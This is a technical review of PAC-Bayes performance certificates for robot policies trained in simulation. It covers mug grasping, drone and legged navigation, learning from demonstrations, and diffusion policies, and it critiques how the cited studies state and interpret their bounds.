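effective N = N / ( 1 + (m − 1) · r )

where m is the number of copies in each group and r is the correlation between the results for two copies of the same base mug. With 500 mugs in groups of 29, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of about 130, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 33. If the base shape alone decides whether a grasp succeeds, the correlation is 1 and the 500 mugs are worth only 17.

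The PAC-Bayes theorem requires independent data points, so putting the effective sample size into its formula would not give a valid bound. A valid approach would treat each base mug and its copies as one data point, with the cost averaged over the copies. Even if no policy ever failed and the posterior equalled the prior, the bound on the failure rate could be no lower than about 33 percent with 17 data points, or about 13.5 percent with all 50 base mugs. This collection therefore cannot give a 7 percent bound for mugs in general, however many copies the program makes. The 50 mugs would also have to be a random sample of mugs, but Ren and colleagues gathered theirs for diversity.

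The policies grasped 98.4 percent of the 500 test mugs, which are resized copies of the base mugs in the third set. Ren and colleagues present this figure as an estimate of the true expected success rate that the certificate bounds. However, none of the test shapes belongs to the population that produced the training mugs, so the certificate doesn't cover them. Checking the bound would require testing the policies on new resized copies of the training shapes.

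The result shows that the policies can grasp mugs of unfamiliar shapes, which is more useful to know than how well they grasp more copies of familiar ones. But it comes from few shapes. A success rate of 98.4 percent means 8 failures in 500 trials. If the test set had 17 base shapes, all 8 could have come from one shape that the policies failed to grasp more than a quarter of the time.

The certificate would have covered the test mugs if Ren and colleagues had let the program choose from the same base shapes for training and testing, because both sets would then have come from one distribution. But the test would have been less informative, since success on a new copy of a familiar mug is weak evidence of success on unfamiliar ones.

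### One home with different furniture

The navigation task has a similar limit. Ren and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a personal robot entering an unseen home or meeting new furniture. Their experiment varies the furniture but always uses the same home, the Sodaville scene from iGibson, which provides realistic images of indoor spaces for robot simulation. For each environment, a program picks one of 293 tables and one of 266 chairs and places them at random between the starting point and the target.

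The lists allow nearly 78,000 pairs of table and chair, and the placement also varies, so exact repeats are very unlikely. The certificate covers new layouts of the same kind in the same home. The environments are still somewhat dependent as samples of tables in general, because they reuse the same tables. If every table is equally likely, 500 draws from 293 tables yield about 240 different ones, so each of these appears about twice on average. The tables repeat much less than the mugs do.

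Every training run takes place in the same home, so the experiment samples only one home, however many furniture layouts it uses. A policy can do well by learning where that home's walls are. The version of the theorem behind these certificates requires at least eight independent environments, so this experiment supports no bound for a second home.

### Why real environments are scarce

A designer who wants a certificate that applies to homes would have to sample them. Even with no failures and no divergence from the prior, certifying a failure rate of 10 percent at 99 percent confidence takes 71 independently drawn homes. If the designer chooses one policy out of 50, the requirement rises to about 110.

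Building physical courses at random can make them independent. In an appendix, Veer and Majumdar describe plans to test their policies on such courses. For the drone, they would place cardboard cylinders at random in a netted area. For the four-legged robot, they would hinge wooden planks together so that they could reset the angles between them. If a random number generator sets the positions and angles each time, the courses are i.i.d. The population is then the set of courses that this procedure can build, which need not resemble a forest or a hillside.

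Training on physical courses would be slow. For the four-legged robot, testing each of 50 policies on 4,000 terrains takes 200,000 rollouts of up to ten seconds each. That is as much as 23 days of continuous running, not counting the time to rebuild the terrain or return the robot to the start.

Designers can instead bring real environments into a simulator, where they can run as many policies as they like. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* that someone has to scan each building with 3D cameras, or scan each object and measure its mass, friction and inertia. This is slow, careful work, so datasets for training robots are much smaller than those for image recognition.

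The choice of what to scan matters as much as the number of scans. Drawing an i.i.d. sample of a city's homes would require a list of all of them, random selection from that list, and access to every home selected. Homes offered by volunteers may differ from the city's other homes. Ten flats with the same floor plan would have the same problem as the resized mugs.

### Adding a generative model to a small sample

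Agarwal and colleagues supplement a small sample of real environments with artificial ones produced by a generative model. The artificial environments don't have to match the real ones, because they affect only the prior.

The method first draws 50 artificial datasets of 50 environments each. An evolution strategy with a fixed random seed trains one policy on each dataset, so the same dataset always yields the same policy. As in Veer and Majumdar's procedure, the 50 policies start with equal prior weight, and the designer uses their results in the N real environments to choose the posterior weights.

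The theory also covers distributions over datasets that are not finite lists. Since each dataset determines a policy, a distribution over datasets implies a distribution over policies. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The divergence between the two dataset distributions is therefore at least as large as that between the corresponding policy distributions, so the designer can safely use the dataset divergence in the bound.

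The main benefit of a generative model is that all the real environments can be used to compute the bound. Veer and Majumdar instead split their environments, using some to train the prior and only the rest to compute the bound.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the two approaches on the drone tunnel. Their "real" environments were simulated tunnels, each with 23 cylinders. The artificial tunnels were the same except for the number of cylinders, which they set at 10, 15, 20, 23, 25 or 30 to see how an inaccurate model would affect the bound. The results below are for 30 cylinders. The totals for the split approach include the 480 tunnels that train its prior.

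| "Real" tunnels | Certified cost, generative model | Estimated true cost | Certified cost, split data | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| 1,480 | 19.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% | 18.4% |

The cost is the share of the flight's 12 planned manoeuvres that the drone does not complete before a collision. A certified cost of 16.8 percent therefore means that the drone completes at least 83.2 percent of its manoeuvres on average. Agarwal and colleagues incorrectly describe this as getting through at least 83.24 percent of environments.

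Artificial data from the generative model helped the bound most when real data were scarce. With 980 tunnels, the model lowered the certified cost by 8.9 points. Judging by the estimated true costs, about 5.9 points of this came from better flying and the other 3 from a smaller gap between the bound and the true cost. With 4,480 tunnels, the certified cost fell by 4.8 points, nearly all of it from better flying. With 980 tunnels, the bound beat the split approach for all six numbers of cylinders, even 10.

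The bounds generally improved as the researchers added cylinders to the artificial tunnels. They were lowest with 30 cylinders, although the "real" tunnels had only 23, so an accurate model did not give the best bound. Policies may learn more from crowded tunnels. The new method also had more training data, since its prior came from 2,500 artificial tunnels and the earlier method's prior came from 480 tunnels. The comparison is fair if artificial tunnels are free and real ones are expensive, but in this experiment a program generated both, and the researchers chose to limit the number of "real" ones.

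For grasping, the generative model produced hollow cylinders of random height and thickness, like mugs without handles. The "real" data were the 500 mugs that Ren and colleagues had used. The certified failure rate fell from 7.0 to 5.4 percent, but the certificate still applied to the same population of mugs, because the 500 in the bound were resized copies of a few base shapes. A generative model can supply a better prior, but extending a certificate to more kinds of mug requires more varied real data.

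### When the data points are steps of one process

In all the certificates so far, a whole environment is one data point. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the data are usually transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Each transition begins in the state where the last one ended, so transitions are not independent and a standard bound does not apply to them.

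Zitouni and colleagues derive a bound for this kind of data. They consider T runs of H steps each in a single Markov decision process. The bound concerns the discounted return, which is the sum of rewards after the reward at each step h is multiplied by γ^(h−1), where γ is below 1. Rewards lie between 0 and R.

The runs may come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. To correct for this, the method multiplies each run's return by the run's probability under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Very large ratios would make the estimate unstable, so the method caps them. Because rewards are never negative, the cap can only lower the estimated return, so the certificate stays valid but becomes more conservative.

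The proof starts by limiting how much a single transition can change the average return. For the transition at step h of one run, the limit is γ^(h−1) · R / T. The squares of these limits, added up over all transitions, come to

R² · (1 − γ^(2H)) / ( T · (1 − γ²) )

McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far a function of independent quantities is likely to stray from its mean. The bound depends on the most that each quantity can change the function, squared and summed over all the quantities. Zitouni and colleagues use Daniel Paulin's version for Markov chains, which multiplies this sum by a measure of the mixing time, so the bound is weaker when the process moves away from its starting conditions more slowly. The final step replaces the prior with the posterior and adds the KL divergence between them, as in the proof for independent environments.

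With γ = 0.99 and runs of 1,000 steps, counting each step as a data point gives a sum of squares of about 50 R²/T. If each run counted as one data point, the sum would be about 10,000 R²/T, because a run's return could vary by almost 100 R. Ignoring constants in Paulin's inequality, counting steps gives a tighter bound when the mixing time is well below 200 steps. A run of 1,000 steps then provides more information than one independent data point, but less than 1,000 of them would.

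The gain depends on a new assumption, that the mixing time is finite. This assumption fails for a robot shut in one of two rooms, because its later states always depend on where it began. The mixing time is also a property of the process, and a designer cannot read it directly from the data as they can the training cost. According to Zitouni and colleagues, Fard and Pineau's earlier bounds grow so quickly with the discount factor that they are uninformative for long tasks. The new bound gave informative values on several simulated control tasks.

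Another way to deal with dependence is to change how the robot gathers data. Sun and colleagues review ergodic control, which steers a robot so that the time it spends in each region matches a chosen distribution. They report that this motion can reduce or remove the correlation between successive measurements, which brings the data closer to i.i.d. Wear, shifting loads and people nearby can still make later data differ from earlier data.

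Neither approach turns a long run in one environment into a sample of many environments. The bound by Zitouni and colleagues certifies the expected return of a policy distribution in a single decision process, with the same rules of motion, rewards and distribution of starting states as in the data. The mixing argument gives no advantage even if the obstacle course is made part of the state and a new course is drawn at the start of each run, because the course then stays fixed and affects the last step as much as the first. A longer run therefore adds no information about other courses, and the designer has to draw more courses to get it.

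## What failure rates have been certified for policies trained by trial and error?

Two studies from 2020 certify policies that learned from simulated attempts, without human demonstrations. Majumdar and colleagues certified that a simulated arm fails to grasp at most 29.4 percent of new objects on average. Veer and Majumdar certified average costs of about 21 to 26 percent for a drone and a four-legged robot, but these are not failure rates, because the cost measures how much of a course the robot leaves unfinished. All the bounds hold with 99 percent confidence over the draw of the training environments.

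### Grasping objects from ShapeNet

In the grasping study, a simulated KUKA arm makes one attempt at each object. The policy chooses a position and a wrist angle, then the gripper moves there, closes and lifts. The grasp succeeds if the gripper raises the object more than 2 centimetres above the table. The loss is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so a bound on the average loss is a bound on the failure rate.

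The policy's input is a depth image and a mask marking which pixels belong to the object. The centre of the mask serves as an estimate of the object's centre of mass. A program converts the depth image into false colours so that it can be processed by VGG16, a network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. VGG16 turns the image into 25,088 numbers, and three further layers reduce these to two horizontal offsets from the estimated centre and a wrist angle.

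Only the weights of those last three layers are random. VGG16 is the same in the prior and the posterior, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence despite its size. The prior over the random weights is a Gaussian with variance 0.01, centred on values very close to zero. The offsets should therefore be small, and the arm should grasp near the object's centre of mass, which is a sensible first guess. The centres are small random numbers instead of exact zeros because units that start out identical would tend to learn the same thing.

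For training, the simulator tried 750 grasps on each of the 2,000 objects, combining 25 positions with 30 wrist angles, for a total of 1.5 million attempts. From the successful grasps for each object, a program picked the one that tolerated the largest error in wrist angle, because the angle affected success far more than the position did. The network then learned to produce grasps close to these targets. The surrogate cost was the distance to the target grasp, and the PAC-Bayes penalty kept the network's weights near the prior.

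The certified success rate was 70.6 percent. On 1,000 objects not used in training, the policy succeeded 82.0 percent of the time.

Majumdar and his co-authors also trained an ordinary network with the same structure and starting weights but without the penalty. Its success rate on test objects was about 78 percent, roughly four points lower than that of the network trained with the penalty, and they attribute the difference to overfitting. The evidence for this is thin. If each network faced 1,000 objects, the difference has a margin of error of about 3.5 points at 95 percent confidence from chance variation in the objects alone. They trained only one network of each kind, so the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs. Also, only the network trained with the penalty had random weights during training, and this kind of noise can improve a network by itself.

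### How much of the gap comes from sampling policies?

The certified failure rate of 29.4 percent is 11.4 points above the 18.0 percent failure rate on test objects. Majumdar and colleagues suspected that they could have lowered the bound by drawing more policies from the posterior. They drew only 1,000, so the bound included a large correction for the chance that those policies failed less often than the posterior average.

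The size of this effect can be calculated from their settings. The correction allows a distance of log(2/0.001)/1,000, or about 0.0076, between the estimated and exact training costs. If the estimated training cost was 18 percent, the same as the test cost, the correction raises it to 23.0 percent. A final bound of 29.4 percent then implies a KL divergence of about 11. With that divergence and an exact training cost, the bound would have been 23.9 percent.

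| What the bound allows for | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (observed rate, assumed equal in training and testing) | 18.0% |
| The limited number of training objects | 21.9% |
| Also the divergence from the prior | 23.9% |
| Also the limited number of policy draws | 29.4% |

The policy draws therefore account for about 5.5 points, nearly half of the gap. This figure depends little on the assumed training cost. If that cost is 10 or 15 percent, the implied divergence is larger, but the sampling correction still adds 5 to 6 points. The rest of the gap does depend on the assumed cost.

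With 30,000 draws, as in the ground-vehicle study, the bound would have been about 24.9 percent, certifying a success rate of 75.1 percent, but this would have taken 60 million simulated grasps instead of 2 million. A different correction could achieve part of this improvement without extra rollouts. The grasping study's correction covers the worst case, in which some policies always fail and others never do, but policies drawn from one narrow Gaussian probably perform similarly. If their average costs had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed spread, would need a correction of about 2 points instead of 5.

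A divergence of 11 is very small for a network with at least 25,088 random weights. Either the penalty kept the posterior close to the prior, or a small change from the prior was enough to learn good grasps. Majumdar and colleagues do not report how often policies drawn from the prior succeed, so it is unclear how much of the 82 percent comes from training and how much from the prior.

### A drone and a walking robot that choose among short movements

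Veer and Majumdar gave their robots a library of motion primitives, which are short, ready-made movements. The neural network picks the next movement based on what the camera shows, so it does not have to control the motors directly. This makes learning easier because the library already contains the designer's knowledge of how the robot moves.

The drone has 25 primitives, each a smooth forward curve to a different end point. A fixed filter scores each primitive by the average depth in the part of the image where the movement would end, which steers the drone towards open space. The filter doesn't account for obstacles along the way, so a network with 13,943 weights takes the whole depth image as input and adds its own score for each primitive. The drone flies the primitive with the highest total score.

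The four-legged robot, a Minitaur, walks by swinging its legs in a regular rhythm. Its network has 944 weights and receives a depth image and 22 readings of the robot's joints and body position. Every half second, roughly once per step, the network sets four numbers: two stride sizes, the amount of steering and the speed of the rhythm. This makes the library infinite, unlike the drone's.

The researchers trained the prior on separate environments by evolution strategies, which need only the cost of each rollout and not the derivatives of the physics simulator. A Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s describes each network weight. The program draws a random number e for every weight, runs the network with weights m + s·e, and runs it again with m − s·e. Averaging over many draws, it estimates the slope of the average cost with respect to m as

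( cost at m + s·e − cost at m − s·e ) · e / (2s)

Suppose a weight starts with m = 0 and s = 2, and e is 0.5. The program tries the values +1 and −1. If the costs are 0.30 and 0.40, this pair contributes −0.0125 to the estimated slope, so the program moves the mean upwards. All the other weights change in the same two rollouts, so one pair gives a very noisy estimate, but averaging over many pairs cancels much of the noise. A similar formula adjusts s. If large changes to a weight lead to higher costs than small ones, the program narrows that weight's distribution.

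For the drone, each update used 50 draws in each of 480 tunnels, or 48,000 simulated flights, and training the prior took about 22 hours on a large cloud computer. The walking robot needed only 100 rollouts per update and about two hours on a desktop. When training stalled, a utility function temporarily replaced the costs until the policy improved again.

They then drew 50 networks from the finished prior and chose the posterior weights by convex optimization on the environments they had kept back. They used 5,000 further tunnels to estimate the drone's true cost.

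| Environments in the bound | Drone: certified cost | Drone: estimated true cost | Walking robot: certified cost | Walking robot: estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | 18.34% | 23.87% | 18.31% |
| 2,000 | 22.99% | 18.42% | 21.93% | 18.29% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | 18.43% | 20.73% | 17.81% |

Quadrupling the number of environments narrowed the gap between the drone's certified and true costs from 7.7 points to 3.1, but the drone flew no better. The walking robot improved by half a point. As with the ground vehicle, extra environments mainly tightened the bound. Better performance would have required a better prior or more networks.

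The KL inverse would have given slightly lower bounds from the same data. Veer and Majumdar report the square-root form for the drone at 1,000 tunnels and the quadratic form everywhere else, and both are looser. The divergence over 50 networks lies between 0 and 3.91, so the improvement can be estimated. The KL inverse would have lowered the drone's bounds from 26.02 percent to about 25 percent and from 21.55 percent to about 21 percent.

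### Why a bound on progress is not a bound on failure

The drone's cost is 1 − t/12, where t is the number of seconds it flies before hitting something, up to the full flight time of 12 seconds. A collision after 9 seconds gives a cost of 0.25, and a flight without a collision gives a cost of 0. The drone always moves forwards, so its flight time indicates how far it got through the tunnel. The walking robot's cost is 1 − d/6, where d is the distance in metres it covers towards a finish line 6 metres away. Its run ends at the finish line or after 10 seconds, so its cost can be above 0 even if it doesn't fall. If it walks steadily but covers only 4.8 metres in 10 seconds, the cost is 0.2.

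Very different drones can therefore have the same average cost. Each of the following averages 0.18 over 100 flights, close to the drone's estimated true cost.

| What happens in 100 flights | Average cost | Flights that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 collide at the start, 82 finish | 0.18 | 18 |
| 36 collide after 6 seconds, 64 finish | 0.18 | 36 |
| All 100 collide after 9.84 seconds | 0.18 | 100 |

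All three drones satisfy the certified bound of 21.55 percent, including the one that never finishes a course. Because a collision has a cost of at most 1, the collision rate is at least as high as the average cost and can be far higher. The certificate therefore does not limit the share of flights that end in a collision.

The certificate limits early collisions. A collision in the first 6 seconds has a cost of at least 0.5, so an average cost of 0.2155 allows at most 43.1 percent of flights to end that soon. For the first 3 seconds, the limit is 28.7 percent. There is no limit on collisions in the last 2.6 seconds, because each has a cost below 0.2155.

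The bound supports the claim that the drone flies, on average, at least 78.45 percent of the planned time before a collision. Veer and Majumdar instead write that the drone will on average "get through 78.45%" of new obstacle courses, and that the walking robot will "traverse 79.27%" of new environments. A reader would naturally take this to mean that the drone finishes 78 courses out of 100. They interpret the result correctly in their appendix, when they describe planned hardware trials in which the cost would depend on the percentage of each course that the robot completes.

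A graded cost helps in training. At the start, nearly every flight may end in a collision, so a failure indicator would give the evolution strategy almost no information about which policies are better. A cost based on progress is lower for a collision after 9 seconds than for one after 2.

But the certificate can use a different cost from the one used in training, as surrogate costs show. Veer and Majumdar could have recorded a 1 for every training flight with a collision and computed a second bound from the same rollouts. If 36 percent of the training flights had ended in a collision, as in the middle row of the table, the certified collision rate with 4,000 tunnels would have been about 40 percent. To claim with 99 percent confidence that both bounds hold together, they would have had to split the 1 percent chance of error between the two bounds.

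Every failed grasp counts in full toward the arm's 29.4 percent, so the drone's 21.55 percent is not a better result.

### Do later certificates improve on these?

Agarwal and colleagues used artificial tunnels to lower the drone's certified cost to 16.8 percent in 2021, but that figure measures progress as well as failure. Recent work has mostly certified other quantities, and none of the studies from 2025 and 2026 described below certifies a lower failure rate for grasping, camera-based navigation or walking on new terrain. A 2026 review by Sun and colleagues lists five PAC-Bayes studies of policies for unseen environments, the newest from 2023.

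*Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) treats a whole trial, with randomly placed obstacles, starting points and goals, as one data point, much as PAC-Bayes control does. Its bound limits how often the robot's estimated regions of uncertainty fail to cover the true values. A robot can make this perception error without hitting anything, or hit something for another reason, so an operator cannot convert the bound into a collision rate without further assumptions.

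*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a small fixed-wing aircraft with a depth camera. Its planner computes a new probabilistic bound at each planning interval. This bound helps the aircraft choose its next manoeuvre, whereas a PAC-Bayes certificate gives an average over new environments before the robot enters any of them. The aircraft succeeded in 8 of 10 randomly sampled real courses, and the two comparison methods succeeded in 4 of 10 each. These rates are rough estimates because there were so few flights, and they are not certified.

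Other certificates describe how well a robot keeps to its path. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains legged robots with a guarantee of robustness along a trajectory, but the guarantee does not bound the share of new terrains that the robot can cross. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) computes a tube around the path of a simulated racing drone. The tube's radius must be smaller than half a gate's width to guarantee that the drone passes through. The rigorously computed radius was too large for every gate, and only an empirical estimate was small enough. The method also failed to certify the policy that flies by camera.

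Two studies apply PAC-Bayes bounds to walking and running bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Zitouni and colleagues tested their bound for dependent data on four of these bodies, recomputing a lower bound on the expected return every 20,000 training steps. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the bound became informative within 100,000 steps and continued to tighten as the policy improved.

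These certificates apply to the same body on the same ground, without a camera. A bound on the return, like a bound on progress, does not give a rate of falls. The program estimates the mixing time from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades, and an estimate that is too low makes the bound too optimistic. To guard against this, Zitouni and colleagues use the largest of several estimates. They found that the bound for HalfCheetah remained useful even when they set the mixing time much too high.

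In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) run a fully trained policy for 100 episodes and train a second network to predict the discounted return. Their certificate bounds the squared error of these predictions, so a policy that always falls over immediately could get an excellent certificate because its return would be easy to predict. They also thin out the data to weaken the dependence between successive measurements, but some may remain, so the i.i.d. assumption may hold only approximately.

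An operator can bound how often a finished policy falls by using the exact calculation for a single fixed policy instead of PAC-Bayes. At the 97.5 percent confidence level that Tasdighi and colleagues use, a hundred independent episodes without a fall would put an upper bound of 3.6 percent on the fall rate.

Their most useful contribution to robot certificates may be the way they divide the data. Veer and Majumdar's 480 tunnels helped to train the prior but did not enter the bound. The recursive method that Tasdighi and colleagues adapted from image classification splits the data into several portions and trains a new posterior on each, with the previous posterior as its prior. It then writes the loss of the new posterior as

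new loss = ( new loss − k · previous loss ) + k · previous loss

where k is a number below 1. The method bounds the two parts separately. The difference in brackets usually varies less than the loss itself when the two posteriors behave alike, so it can have a tighter bound. The last term already has a bound from the step before, and multiplying it by k shrinks whatever slack that bound contains. Every portion of the data thus contributes to the final certificate.

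In tests on a simulated humanoid, six rounds of this procedure gave bounds about as tight as ordinary bounds computed from twice as much data. The original version was for classification errors, which are either 0 or 1, as are collisions and failed grasps. A designer could therefore apply it to a robot's failure rate, provided that each data point is an independent environment. Tasdighi and colleagues have so far used the procedure only for prediction errors in simulation, and they describe testing it on a physical robot as the next major step.

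## What failure rates have been certified for policies learned from demonstrations?

Ren and colleagues certified failure rates for policies first trained to imitate a person: at most 7.0 percent for grasping mugs and 25.9 percent for crossing a furnished home. For pushing boxes, they certified an average cost of at most 9.6 percent in an easy version of the task and 19.0 percent in a hard one. All four bounds apply to simulated environments and hold with 99 percent confidence.

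Imitation alone does not guarantee a bound on a policy's failure rate. The demonstrator may have used a grasp that works on only some mugs, or the network may have copied it badly. Ren and colleagues therefore use the demonstrations only to build a prior distribution over policies. They then use the policies' results in new environments to adjust the policy distribution and compute the bound.

### Turning demonstrations into a prior

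A person gave the demonstrations in the simulator, using a six-axis mouse for the arm and a keyboard for the mobile robot. Marking five different grasps along the rim of each of 60 mugs took about an hour. For the boxes and the home, showing two different solutions in each environment took about 90 minutes per task.

A conditional variational autoencoder then learns from these recordings. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an observation and the person's action and compresses them into a short list of numbers, the latent variable z. The decoder takes the observation and z and tries to reproduce the action. Training minimizes

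reconstruction error + weight · KL( encoder's distribution of z ‖ standard normal distribution )

The second term keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal, so after training a designer can draw z from a standard normal, give it to the decoder with a new observation, and get an action resembling one the person might have taken. For a mug, different values of z produce grasps at different points on the rim. For a box, one z describes a whole push, and for the mobile robot it describes three successive steps. Ren and colleagues used ten numbers for z in the mug and navigation tasks and five in the box task.

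The encoder was then set aside and the decoder was frozen. Each policy combines the frozen decoder with one value of z, and the prior over policies is the standard normal distribution over z. In the navigation task, for instance, the robot draws one z before a rollout and keeps it until the end.

### Adjusting only the latent distribution

The posterior is also a normal distribution over z, with its own mean and variance for each latent number. It starts out equal to the prior. Ren and colleagues adjust the means and variances by natural evolution strategies, a variant of the trial-and-error method that Veer and Majumdar used for their priors. Each round has three steps:

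1. For every training environment, the program draws several values of z from the posterior and runs the resulting policies.
2. To the cost of each rollout it adds log(posterior density / prior density) at that z, multiplied by 1/(4N√R), where R is the penalty term in the square-root bound.
3. It averages the adjusted cost times (z − m) over all rollouts, where m is the posterior mean, and moves the mean in the opposite direction. A similar rule changes the variance.

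An ordinary evolution strategy divides (z − m) by the variance, so its steps grow as the distribution narrows. A natural evolution strategy cancels that division, so its steps shrink instead. The gradient of the divergence between two normal distributions can be computed exactly, but Ren and colleagues estimated it from the same random draws as the cost because they found that the exact gradient overwhelmed the noisy cost estimate.

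With 500 environments, this stage took about 3 hours for mugs on a machine with 96 processor threads. It took about 30 hours for navigation, which required rendering the rooms on eight graphics processors. Ren and colleagues then sampled 10,000 policies for the mugs and 25,000 for each of the other tasks, and computed the final bound with the KL inverse.

### Results in simulation

| Task | N | Certified rate | Prior, measured | Posterior, measured |
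|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 500 | 86.1% | 84.2% | 92.9% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 2,000 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 94.5% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 500 | 75.4% | 74.9% | 86.3% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 74.9% | 86.4% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 2,000 | 81.0% | 74.9% | 86.4% |
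| Crossing a home | 500 | 72.3% | 65.4% | 79.1% |
| Crossing a home | 1,000 | 74.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

The measured rates come from 500 test mugs, whose base shapes differ from those in training, and from 2,000 test environments for each of the other tasks. In every row, the rate certified after adjustment is higher than the measured rate of the prior learned by imitation. On the hard pushing task, going from 500 to 2,000 boxes raised the certificate by 5.6 points and the measured rate by 0.1. The studies without demonstrations showed the same pattern.

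A mug grasp counts as a success if the arm lifts the mug's centre of mass by 10 centimetres without the gripper's palm touching the mug. The grasping study by Majumdar and colleagues, which certified a failure rate of 29.4 percent, required only a 2-centimetre lift. But that study covered many kinds of objects, while this one covers resized copies of a few mugs, so comparing the two bounds doesn't measure how much the demonstrations helped.

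The mobile robot succeeds if it reaches the target within 100 steps without touching the furniture or a wall. At each step it uses a colour and depth image to choose between moving 20 centimetres forwards or backwards and turning about 11 degrees. The simulator places the robot directly at its next position instead of simulating its wheels, so the 25.9 percent bound does not account for slipping or imprecise turns.

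### How the latent variable keeps the divergence small

The frozen decoder adds nothing to the KL divergence, like the VGG16 network in the grasping study by Majumdar and colleagues, so only the five or ten latent numbers contribute to it. Halving the standard deviation of all ten adds about 3.2, while doing the same for 10,000 network weights would add about 3,200.

Ren and colleagues list the means and standard deviations of their posteriors, so the divergences can be calculated. Together, the divergences and the certificate imply a training cost, which is shown below beside the measured cost (100 percent minus the reported success rate).

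| Task | N | Divergence | Implied training cost | Measured test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 5.4 | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 4.7 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Crossing a home | 1,000 | 7.7 | 17.3% | 20.1% |

The mug figures are approximate because the listed posterior is labeled N = 1,000, while the published bound is for N = 500. Three of the ten latent variables account for about 90% of the mug divergence, so the adjustment hardly changed the other seven.

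Most of the gap between the 1.6 percent training cost and the 7.0 percent bound comes from the limited number of mugs. With 500 mugs and no divergence, the bound would be about 5.1 percent. The divergence raises it to 6.1 percent, and the correction for sampling policies raises it to 7.0 percent. A divergence of 100, which is small for a distribution over all of a network's weights, would have given a bound of about 26 percent.

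Moving away from the prior therefore increased the bound's penalty term by much less than it reduced the failure rate. If Ren and colleagues had certified the prior itself, its failure rate of 16.7 percent would have given a bound of about 24 percent with 500 mugs.

The small latent variable also limits the second stage, which can favour some behaviours the decoder already produces but cannot teach it new ones. Ren and colleagues expected fewer latent dimensions to limit how much the second stage could adjust the policy, but with more than 20 they had difficulty learning a well-organized latent space.

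### What "success" means for the boxes

The cost for pushing is continuous and depends on how far the box's centre of mass is from the target region at the end of the run. Ren and colleagues nevertheless report "success rates" for this task and state that the expected success rate is at least one minus the bound. They do not define success for the boxes or give the formula for the cost.

Judging by the table above, the simulated "success rate" is probably one minus the average cost, rather than the share of pushes that left the box in the target region. If success meant reaching that region, where the cost is zero, the failure rate would normally be higher than the average cost, as with the collisions of Veer and Majumdar's drone. But the implied average costs in training, 5.7 and 13.6 percent, nearly equal the reported failure rates in testing, 6.3 and 13.6 percent. These figures could also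 be this close if almost every failed push received a cost close to 1, but that seems less likely.

If so, the certified 88.8 percent for the easy task is not the share of boxes that reach the target, just as the drone's certificate did not give the share of courses it finishes.

### Why varied demonstrations helped

For navigation, Ren and colleagues compared two priors with similar success rates before adjustment. Policies from one took varied routes around the furniture, while in an illustrated example, policies from the other all went through a narrow gap on the left. The prior with varied routes trained faster and, after adjustment, led to 79.9 percent success in test environments, compared with 70.6 percent for the other.

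A varied prior matters because the decoder is frozen. If every z sends the robot through the left-hand gap, no distribution over z can send it through the right-hand one, however far the posterior diverges from the prior. When another layout narrows or blocks the left-hand gap, the second stage has no better behaviour to select. With a varied prior, the posterior can concentrate on values of z that send the robot through the wider gap. If half of the prior's probability leads to good routes, restricting the distribution to that half gives a divergence of only log 2, about 0.7.

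Random variation among test layouts is too small to explain the 9.3-point difference. Variation between training runs might explain part of it, since Ren and colleagues report only one success rate for each prior.

### The difficulty with long tasks

The autoencoder needed a lot of tuning, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to compress long image sequences into one latent variable. They give pouring water as an example of a task the method can't handle, because the robot has to pick up a mug, tilt it and put it back, and the camera image changes greatly throughout. They suggest learning a separate latent distribution for each stage of the task.

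Dividing the task into three stages would loosen the bound only modestly. Divergences of independent latent variables add up, so three stages with a divergence of 3.7 each would total about 11. With the same training cost and number of mugs as in the grasping task, the bound would rise from 7.0 to about 8.9 percent. The harder problem is to learn a decoder whose behaviours include good ways of doing the whole task.

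### PAC-Bayes for diffusion policies

Diffusion policies have since become a standard way to learn from demonstrations. In *PAC-DP*, published in July 2026, Yeganegi and colleagues apply PAC-Bayes to training these policies. Ordinary diffusion training adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions and teaches a network to predict that noise from the noisy actions and the robot's observations, with squared error as the loss. In these experiments, the robot produces a sequence of actions by removing the predicted noise in ten steps.

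Yeganegi and colleagues give each weight of the noise-predicting network a mean and a variance, except in the layers that process the observations. When they made those layers random too, success on their hardest task fell from as much as 85.8 percent to 27.8 percent or less. They train the network to minimize

L + √( 2L · K / N ) + 2K / N, where K = w · KL(posterior‖prior) + log(2√N / delta)

Here L is the average noise-prediction loss and w is a weight between 0.000001 and 0.0001. This would be a valid PAC-Bayes bound on the expected loss if w were 1, the loss were between 0 and 1, and the data were independent. When w is 0.00001, a divergence of 100,000 counts as 1. Yeganegi and colleagues chose such small weights because larger ones kept the network too close to its prior and made the robot fail more often.

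The objective therefore works as a regularizer and does not provide a certificate. The paper reports no numerical bound. It leaves the squared error uncapped, arguing that it falls below 1 early in training, and runs the policy with the posterior means instead of randomly drawn weights. Samples cut from the same demonstration are also not independent.

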